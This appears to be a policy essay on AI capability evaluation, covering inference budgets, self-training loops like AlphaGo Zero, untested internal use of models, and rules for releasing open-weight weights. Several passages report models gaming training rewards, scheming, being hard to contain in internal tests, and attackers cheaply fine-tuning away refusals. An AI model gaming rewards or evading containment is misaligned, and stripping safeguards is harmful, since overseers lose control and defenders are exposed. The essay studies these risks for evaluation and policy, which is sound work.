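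A flat curve may also mean only that the model has stopped benefiting from making a single run longer. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate runs and counted the best answer, the share of HealthBench tasks with a good answer rose from 50% to 78%, and the share of correct answers on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. Someone still has to recognise the best of the ten answers, which may be hard in medicine. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, dividing the budget added only about 3 points, and the newest models did slightly worse on FrontierMath than with a single long run.

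More tokens cannot make up for every weakness in a model. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of designing the physical layout of electronic circuits, GLM-5.3 used an average of 34.5 million tokens per task and scored 0.48. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million.

But the budget at which one model stops improving is a poor guide to where the next will stop. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while most later ones kept improving with larger budgets. An evaluator who set the cap where Opus 4 stopped improving would have missed part of what its successors could do.

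## Using inference inside the laboratory to train the next model

A developer can also use inference compute before release to make training data. The developer lets a model work for a long time on hard problems, keeps the best results, and trains the model to produce similar results quickly. The improved model then tackles harder problems, and the cycle repeats. If this works well for language models, their capabilities can keep rising between large pre-training runs, and the developer will have used each new version internally before any test tied to release.

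### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

The best-documented example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a neural network that looks at a position and produces two things. One is p, a probability for each possible move, and the other is v, a prediction of who will win. Training repeated four steps:

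1. **Search.** From each position, the program explored 1,600 possible continuations, which took about 0.4 seconds. It used p to decide which moves to examine and v to judge where they led. It then gave each move a new probability, π, based on how often the search had explored it. These probabilities usually favoured much stronger moves than p did.
2. **Play.** The program used π to choose moves for both sides until the game ended. The rules then determined the result, z, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
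3. **Train.** The program adjusted the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π × ln p. The first part penalises wrong predictions of the winner, and the second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and the search's.
4. **Repeat.** The improved network guided the next round of searches, which made them stronger too.

The network started with random parameters. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. With search, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. Without search, it reached 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that needed search and 176 graphics chips to play at that level.

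Training had therefore moved a lot of ability from the search into the network. But search still added over 2,100 points, so the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program. If language models behave similarly, a model trained on its own best work will still gain from a large token budget, so a test with a small budget will understate its ability.

### Where the idea came from

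A few months earlier, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) had introduced the same loop, called Expert Iteration, for the board game Hex. In it, a fast network (the "apprentice") learns to imitate a slow search (the "expert").

Their experiments show how much one round of the loop can add. The original expert simulated 10,000 games before each move. After training on its choices, the apprentice played about as well without any search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the apprentice then guided the search, the new expert beat the original in 97% of games. Using the apprentice halved the search speed, but giving the original expert twice as many simulations raised its win rate to only 56%.

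Anthony and colleagues explain that progress depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice, and on how closely the next apprentice can match the expert. The loop stops when either source of progress runs out. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, eventually could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the results of its own search, according to Forethought's essay.

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) extended the idea beyond games. A system could break a question into parts and answer each one, or think for longer, and then learn to give the resulting answer directly. Christiano was mainly interested in safety. If a model starts out with good aims and longer thinking preserves them, repeating the loop might make it very capable without making it dangerous.

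### Raising capability without a larger pre-training run

Ord applied the loop to language models in Forethought's essay. A developer would take a model such as GPT-4o, let it reason at length, and train a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning. The new model would then reason at length, and the cycle would repeat. Each cycle might take much less time than the interval between major pre-training runs. In a milder version, the developer has a model reason at length to write better data for the next pre-training run. Ord thinks this would mostly allow pre-training to keep growing as it had before.

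The loop still takes compute, but most of it is inference. Suppose a model with N parameters solves a problem once in every k attempts, and each attempt is T tokens long. Finding one right answer takes 2 × N × T × k FLOP and training on it once takes 6 × N × T, so the search for answers uses k/3 times as much compute as the training. With a 70-billion-parameter model, a 1% success rate and a billion tokens of right answers, one turn takes:

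Generating the answers: 2 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹¹ = 1.4 × 10²² FLOP

Training on the right ones: 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Together that is about 2% of the compute needed to pre-train such a model on 1.4 trillion tokens. The EU counts the first line, the compute used to generate the answers, if the data is private. A rule that ignored it would miss nearly all of the compute. As Ruiloba Portilla explains, MIRI's proposed agreement would require approval and oversight for training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban post-training runs above 10²³. One turn of this loop exceeds the lower limit if generating the answers counts, but uses 1/24 of that limit if it doesn't.

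### Why the loop depends on checking

The developer needs a reliable way to separate good results from bad ones, which the rules provide in Go. A reader commenting on Christiano's post points out that somebody wins even when both sides play badly, so the network's predictions are still tested against real outcomes. Go also provides harder problems automatically, because the opponent improves along with the program.

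Computers can check many proofs and programs, but a developer still has to find new problems that the model solves only some of the time. A problem the model never solves yields no right answers to train on, and one it always solves leaves it little to learn.

A faulty check does more damage in training than in ordinary use. When right answers are rare, even a fairly strict check can accept more wrong answers than right ones. A customer who relied on it would probably get one bad answer, while a developer would train the model on every wrong answer it accepted and start the next turn of the loop from that model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more capable models become better at gaming the rewards they get in training, so a check that worked in one turn could fail in a later one.

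Ord thinks extra inference might still improve training data in fields without clear answers. A developer could generate many essays, have a model edit them several times, and keep those that seem most original and free of errors. But if a model also judges the essays, training will reinforce its mistakes along with its good judgements. Among dangerous capabilities, the loop therefore suits hacking much better than biology, where results are slow to check.

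Ord was unsure whether the loop would work for language models. It might level off quickly, need more parameters at each iteration, or take years of engineering.

### What developers are known to do

Reinforcement learning on reasoning closely resembles this loop, because it also trains a model on its own successful attempts. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a process much like one full round of the loop. The company trained a model with reinforcement learning, used its good answers to fine-tune the original base model, and then did more reinforcement learning.

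Kimi K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than K3, which shows how much capability a developer can add without a new base model. Training on the model's own successful attempts may not explain all of the improvement.

Synthetic data is common too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its tests, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material. That phrase doesn't specify which models wrote the data or how long they worked on it. Developers also train smaller models from larger ones that the public cannot use. For example, Meta distilled its April 2025 Llama 4 models partly from Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that was still in training.

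Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the preconditions for Ord's loop are "clearly in place" but that the loop is not directly observable in public data. The preconditions are small, overtrained models and the falling price of inference, which make long reasoning cheap to produce in bulk. These trends are weak evidence that any company runs the loop, because both also save money on serving customers and would probably exist without the loop.

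*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, which has seen more than the public data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance with research, a broader effect than training a model on its own best work.

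Much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't show whether the gains spread to work that is harder to check. Li and colleagues found that training on mathematics could also improve programming when teacher and student shared a base model, but programming is also easy to check. AlphaGo Zero shows that the gains can eventually run out even with a perfect check, but not when that would happen with a language model.

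### Testing comes after the first use

A company can run its best model far more than any evaluator or customer can. Suppose it trains a model with 100 billion active parameters using 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days. If the same chips then ran the model at the same FLOP per second, they would generate about 5.6 trillion tokens a day, enough for roughly 55,000 runs of 100 million tokens. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, but even a tenth of that output would allow 5,500 runs a day. By comparison, AISI gave each model ten runs of that length on The Last Ones.

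Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. More than two dozen sources told Mills about debates over whether the strongest internal models are safe to release, and described some models as difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. If a company decides never to release such a model, it may never run a release evaluation on it.

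According to Anthropic's published account, early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, so the company held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use, which it had not done for any earlier model. Employees began using an early version on 24 February 2026, about six weeks before the public announcement. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic decided to release it only to a small number of partners.

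The 24-hour review was better than none, but it was too short to catch some of the most important risks. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the most concerning behaviour emerged only in later, monitored internal use. A day is long enough to run many short tests in parallel, but not to run a task that takes an agent a week.

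A release evaluation may also test a different version from the one employees used. Unless Anthropic says otherwise, the results in its system card come from the final version with its safeguards in place. Yet IST reports that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Good results for the final version are therefore weak evidence about the risks in the weeks before release.

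Tying tests to training instead of release is difficult if capability rises in many small steps. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) say that each iteration improved the program slightly. A rule that requires a test before or after one large training run would miss most of a gradual rise like this. Testing after a fixed amount of reinforcement learning or a fixed number of weeks would work better, though any interval leaves some internal use untested.

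Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. This would give evaluators time to test the model before an especially consequential internal use. The rule would also have to define when repeated small updates amount to a new model. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and public models to widen without new rules. Preparing a model for customers takes work that doesn't help build its successor, and as progress speeds up, a delay of the same length means a larger difference in capability.

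### What developers disclose about testing before internal use

In 2025, companies differed on whether outside safety tests finished before a model's broad internal use. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, surveyed developers in *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025). One developer answered that the tests had finished before broad internal use, and another that they had finished afterwards. A third had completed outside tests beforehand for hacking, scheming (the model secretly pursuing its own aims) and the model's awareness of its own situation. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before broad use began.

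*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommended that companies' safety policies require tests for scheming before companies use a model internally. By July 2026, some evaluators wanted outside testing during training, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with bad aims could already cause harm during training or internal tests. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

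The most detailed outside assessments now come from METR. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the most capable internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared with it, and METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically rather than in step with model releases. The public sees only part of what such assessments find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

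Outside review can also arrive late. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of 15 July, including the risk that they would greatly speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July.

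## Evaluations and release decisions that cover the other routes

Evaluators already have methods that would catch much of what today's tests miss, and most are cheap compared with training a leading model. Evaluators could match their test budgets to what attackers can afford, test the model versions attackers would build, and repeat the tests as prices fall. Legal solutions are harder, because duties on companies and cloud services do little to stop someone running an open-weight model on a private machine.

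### Setting the budget by what attackers can afford

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a curve over inference compute, along with the rest of the test protocol. Producing the curve takes no more compute than testing at the largest budget, provided evaluators record how many tokens each successful run used. For example, one set of runs with a budget of 50 million tokens also shows which successes a cap of 2.5 or 10 million would have missed. The curve shows what almost anyone could do at low budgets and what a well-funded group could do at high ones.

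To decide where the curve should stop, evaluators first need a particular attacker in mind. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares the path to harm to a ladder. Every attacker starts with some of the rungs, and the question is which of the missing ones the model supplies. Once evaluators have chosen an attacker, the budget follows from money:

number of runs = attacker's money / (tokens per run × price per token)

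At the prices AISI reports, $10,000 buys about 118 runs of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6, or about 8,400 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the price of Opus-level performance falls ninefold in a year, the slowest of Epoch AI's estimates, the same money will buy about 1,060 runs at that level. Evaluators can measure the success rate over perhaps 100 runs and use the pass@k formula to estimate the chance of at least one success in 1,060, with an uncertainty range.

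This method covers longer reasoning, repeated attempts and long agent runs. It also allows a fair assessment of overtrained small models, because the same budget pays for more runs of them. AISI already publishes curves of progress against tokens for its simulated networks.

Next year's prices are the weak point in a forecast budget. The highest estimate of how much prices fall in a year is 100 times the lowest, so the budget could be wrong by a factor of 100. Evaluators should publish the price they assumed so that others can redo the calculation. They should also check why a performance curve flattens, since McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit or a cap on turns can look like the limit of a model's ability.

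### Testing the model an attacker would build

Nobody can recall published weights, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this makes every step before publication more important. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that pre-release tests should therefore include ways a malicious user could feasibly modify the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models.

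They imagined a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they first made a version that almost never refused a request and kept its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared it with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its threshold for high capability.

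The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It scored about the same as o3 on outside tests from the non-profit SecureBio. The hacking version barely improved. Its score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error, and neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon.

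Extra inference helped little. Taking the most common of many answers did not raise the biology scores, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking exercise to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be feasible for someone searching source code offline, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system. AISI and Irregular paid roughly $10 per attempt for much longer runs. At that price, 367 attempts would cost $3,670, so cost alone would not stop the offline attacker.

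OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the modified model had not reached high capability. The results contributed to the decision to publish, as did a comparison with other open-weight models, which had already reached similar scores on most of the biology tests. OpenAI did not fine-tune those competitors, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on comparisons alone, because a series of releases, each slightly ahead of the last, could take open-weight models past a dangerous level even if no single release looked like a large step. Developers therefore also need a fixed limit on the capability of the models they release.

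The study may still have underestimated a determined attacker, because the training data was limited, the agent software was simple, and nobody tried restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. Even so, it is the best public example of its kind. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported such tests before release.

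One likely reason is the compute required. Attackers can also compress a model, merge it with another or cut parts out of it, and even ordinary fine-tuning has many settings. Casper and colleagues say that testing every combination would take too much compute and that no standard procedure exists. Removing safeguards, by contrast, is cheap. They note that even when a model resists thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, running them may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Evaluators can therefore assume that an open-weight model's refusals will disappear, and focus on how much capability an attacker could add.

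### Training a student before selling access

A developer can estimate how much a closed model would teach a copier by copying it first. It would collect answers through the interface that customers will use, with the safeguards on and the reasoning hidden, and fine-tune an open-weight model on them. The useful measure is how much of the gap between student and teacher the training closes:

share of gap closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

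When Kopiczko and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on the visible actions and summaries of GPT-5.6 Luna, the student closed 61% of the gap on AppWorld tasks and 36% on SWE-bench Verified. The closest published case for dangerous capabilities is an experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues. Their student models closed about 40% of the gap in one hazardous field and learned more from stronger teachers. No developer appears to have published such a test of its own model before releasing it.

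The student has to be a good one. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, studied teachers whose outputs had been altered to make them less useful for training. Earlier researchers had tested such defences with students that learned equally from every answer. Allouah and colleagues let the student estimate the value v of each answer and weight it in proportion to

e^(η × v)

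where η sets how selective the student is. If η × v is 2 for one answer and 0 for another, the student gives the first about 7.4 times as much weight. Against the best defences, this raised the students' accuracy by roughly 50% relative to equal weighting. An evaluator with a passive student would have thought the defences much stronger than they were. The experiments covered only mathematics, and a real copier could do better still by choosing new questions.

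A company with a leading closed model can afford the test. DeepSeek used only about $10,000 of chip time to create the data for its R1 students. The result is harder to interpret, because a competitor would follow distillation with its own reinforcement learning, and the test student would not show the effect of that further training. A student that learns little is therefore weak reassurance. Wallace and colleagues, for example, saw no improvement when they trained gpt-oss on successful hacking attempts by an internal precursor of o3.

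The test is more useful for comparing ways to release the same model. A developer could train one student on the model's full reasoning, one on summaries and one on final answers, then compare how much each student learns. Allouah and colleagues found that students learned something even from commercial models' summaries, so a developer should measure how much protection hiding the reasoning provides before relying on it.

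### Testing again

A developer can roll back a closed model if tests or users reveal problems after release, but for an open-weight model, later tests can only warn defenders. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It can't do the same with copies of gpt-oss-120b that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues put the model's downloads at more than three million a month.

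Fixed test dates are easy to enforce, but a price cut or better agent software can make a result obsolete before the next test. A sensible rule would require a test every six months, and extra tests when the price of a run falls tenfold, when the developer raises its customers' limits, or when a new tool clearly improves other models. Evaluators could start with tasks the model narrowly failed last time and repeat the full set only if it now solves some of them. Four full repeats a year of AISI's capture-the-flag exercises, with five runs at each, would cost only about $14,200 per model.

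AISI and METR already repeat some of their work, and AISI plans to keep testing leading open-weight models. But Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of modified versions are in circulation, and nobody can keep testing them all. Evaluators can stop testing a model once a freely available one does the same dangerous tasks more cheaply, since attackers then have little reason to use the older model.

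### Using the lag to prepare

On AISI's hacking tests, open-weight models match closed ones after 4 to 7 months. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls such an interval an "adaptation buffer". Reaching the frontier costs more each year, but the cost of any fixed capability falls quickly. Permanently preventing a particular capability from spreading would therefore take controls that became more intrusive and less effective over time. Delaying its spread is more realistic, provided that defenders use the time to adapt.

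A release decision made on this basis would give a date by which defenders should expect an unprotected equivalent and list what they need to finish before then. Toner suggests that developers can lengthen this period by keeping their strongest models closed for a while, and evaluators can do so by getting better at predicting dangerous capabilities. Earlier warning from developers would also help. If Anthropic had alerted defenders when its employees began using Mythos Preview, defenders would have had about six more weeks.

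Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried limited access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos, while OpenAI offers vetted defenders different levels of access to its hacking-capable models. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, support the approach but describe its drawbacks: most people wait longer to benefit from a new model, outsiders cannot easily check the developer's claims about it, and organisations without access fall behind.

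Ee and Kraprayoon also argue that access alone achieves little. AI now finds software flaws faster than people can test and install the fixes, and many hospitals, water utilities and ports lack the staff to use a powerful model. They want governments to decide who needs help first, pay for tools that work in those organisations, and send engineers to install them. This would cost far more than any of the evaluations. CEPS (2026), a European think tank, adds that deciding who counts as a defender is politically difficult.

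Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* is more sceptical. It notes that earlier fears about open models, such as a flood of disinformation, came and went. It also leaves open how much important software people can fix during months of private access, and how much they will never fix. The software that will never be fixed is the better argument against long restrictions, because waiting does not make it safer.

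The length of the period is uncertain too. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Larger inference budgets can do this without anyone releasing a new model. Evaluators should therefore test the best existing open-weight models with large inference budgets before counting on several months, in case one already has the capability.

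Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation less effective, but it deserves only modest credit in this calculation because distillation explains only part of how quickly open-weight models catch up. It also prevents outside auditors from seeing how the model reached its answer. A developer can reduce this harm and keep most of the benefit by showing auditors the full reasoning under a confidentiality agreement.

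### Putting legal duties on companies or on inference

Ord discusses several ways to adapt the law. One keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and adds a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to make use of a lot of inference. Ord concedes that this would blur a clear boundary. It would also cover a large share of new models, since most leading ones are now trained this way. Another option is to define the regulated models by what they can do with a large inference budget. Ord thinks the EU could do this under its existing powers, but California could not under SB 53.

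A third option is to regulate the company. Ord thinks the case for this becomes stronger if companies improve their models internally, out of public view. The American state laws already do this in part, because their main duties depend on a company's revenue as well as a model's training compute. Without the compute condition, a large company would also have to assess its distilled and overtrained models. Most of the cost would fall on companies that can afford it. But a start-up that distilled a competitor's model would still escape these duties. The corrections to the compute count that Pistillo and Villalobos propose have an advantage here, because they apply to a model regardless of who made it.

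*The Inference Gap*, which Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, would regulate inference directly. It makes three proposals:

- Providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can choose for one call to the model.
- Evaluators run dangerous-capability tests at that budget.
- Providers keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses and show them to auditors on request.

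Piochi would add these as technical annexes to the EU's code of practice and says that none of them needs a research breakthrough. Testing at the largest budget a provider offers is a clear improvement on testing at an arbitrary one. But a limit per call doesn't cap the total an agent can use, because an agent can make hundreds of calls during one task. McFadyen and colleagues allowed their models only 16,000 reasoning tokens per call on the general benchmarks, yet some runs could use 30 million tokens in total. Providers should declare a limit per task or per customer instead, though a customer could get around it by opening several accounts.

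Piochi acknowledges that open-weight models have no provider to enforce a budget, so their developers could only publish information about them. The proposals also leave out distillation, which he thinks needs separate disclosure of where a model's training data came from. The records are useful only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which researchers cannot yet guarantee.

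*Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, examines twenty tools that a regulator of inference could use. Six monitor use, for example by counting each customer's tokens. Seven verify claims, for example by proving cryptographically which model produced an answer. Seven enforce limits, for example by filtering outputs or suspending accounts. Fifteen of the twenty build on something that AI companies or cloud providers already sell or operate.

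Ansari then rates each tool against developers, deployers (whoever runs the model), users and people who fine-tune it, at three levels of resources. Thirteen tools are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. Seventeen are inadequate against a state that runs the model itself, and the other three offer only partial protection: secure hardware that attests to what it ran, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and limits on how fast a customer can send requests. The main reason is that most of the tools work on a provider's platform, which a state with its own servers does not need.

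The ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second person checked seven of the twenty readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five. The ratings are also based on commercial services, and Ansari treats models running on people's own computers as outside their coverage. They therefore largely omit criminal groups with a downloaded model and one server, although such groups escape a provider's controls just as a state does.

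Monitoring inference also raises a privacy problem that monitoring training does not, because a regulator who inspects requests learns what individuals are asking, not just what a company is doing. Ansari compares this legally to communications surveillance. The tools are still worth having against ordinary customers of closed models, who are numerous and mostly have few resources. Ansari would keep compute thresholds for identifying which models need attention in the first place.

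### The case for thresholds and better elicitation

A defender of the present system could accept much of this and still see no need for new rules. If compute thresholds are meant to give early warning, evaluators can simply raise a token budget that is too low.

The gpt-oss study supports this position, since none of the methods OpenAI tried made the model much better at hacking. AISI also found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens did not change which closed models the open-weight models matched, so the smaller budget was enough, at least for measuring the lag.

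But OpenAI did its study in 2025, before the models that AISI says make good use of very large budgets. The study also weakens the case for relying on thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b was trained with only about half the compute of the EU's threshold, so the threshold would have missed the model that received the most thorough published test of any open-weight model. OpenAI ran that test by choice. Thresholds with good elicitation are probably enough to warn governments about new capabilities, but they are not enough for deciding whether to publish the weights of a particular smaller model.

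### One model under both procedures

The decisions would differ in a hypothetical case where a small company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. An open-weight teacher model with 100 billion active parameters generated 1 trillion of those tokens, which the company keeps private.

Training: 6 × 3 × 10¹⁰ × 1.2 × 10¹³ = 2.16 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Teacher's writing: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ FLOP

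The total is about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a quarter of the EU's threshold and 1/42 of the American states' threshold. The company isn't required to test the model for dangerous capabilities, but does so anyway. It tests the model ten times on a simulated network attack, with 2.5 million tokens per run. The model fails all ten runs, and the company publishes the weights.

Under the revised procedure, a quick check first shows that the model is close to the best open-weight models, so it needs a full test. The evaluators assume the attacker is a criminal group willing to spend $5,000 on a type of target. At $0.10 per million tokens, a run of 50 million tokens costs $5, so the group can afford 1,000 runs. The evaluators remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it for hacking and make 200 runs. Twelve succeed, none before 10 million tokens.

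The measured success rate is 6%, and the true rate is probably between 3% and 10%. If attempts are independent and failures have no consequences, 50 runs costing $250 give a 95% chance of at least one success if the true rate is 6%, and a 78% chance if it is 3%. The best existing open-weight model failed all 200 of its runs, so its true rate is probably below 1.5%. Publishing the new model would therefore give attackers a capability they don't already have.

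| Step | Present procedure | Revised procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for testing | Company's choice | Model is close to the best open-weight models |
| Version tested | As released | Without refusals and fine-tuned for hacking |
| Runs | 10 of 2.5 million tokens | 200 of 50 million tokens |
| Successes | 0 | 12 |
| Best existing open-weight model | Not tested | 0 successes in 200 runs |
| Decision | Publish the weights | Sell access with safeguards and warn defenders |
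| Afterwards | Nothing further | Test again within six months and reconsider publishing |

Before selling access, the company would also train a student model on the model's answers to check that the closed release did not let customers copy the same capability. It could publish the weights later, once defenders had prepared or a similar model was freely available, as long as the capability stayed below a fixed ceiling.

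The two procedures often lead to the same decision. If the model had failed all 200 runs, the company would have published it under either procedure. It could also have published the model if existing open-weight models had been just as good at the attack and all of them were below the ceiling. The revised procedure changes the outcome only when a model crosses the ceiling or adds a dangerous capability that attackers cannot already download.

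Running both models 200 times costs about $2,000, if both have the same price per token. Fine-tuning costs much more. Training the model cost about $3 million, assuming $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A worst-case study with the $1 million budget that OpenAI assumed as a minimum would add a third to that. A large company could easily afford this, but a small one might decide not to publish.

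That would be a real loss. Casper and colleagues point out that publishing DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model, and AISI says some of its own safety research requires access to weights. The quick check therefore matters as much as the full test, because it would exempt most small developers' models. For the few that remain, a public institute could pay for the fine-tuning, much as AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. University groups that make ordinary modifications to a published model should not have to repeat the work, since a good worst-case test of the original already covers the changes they are likely to make.
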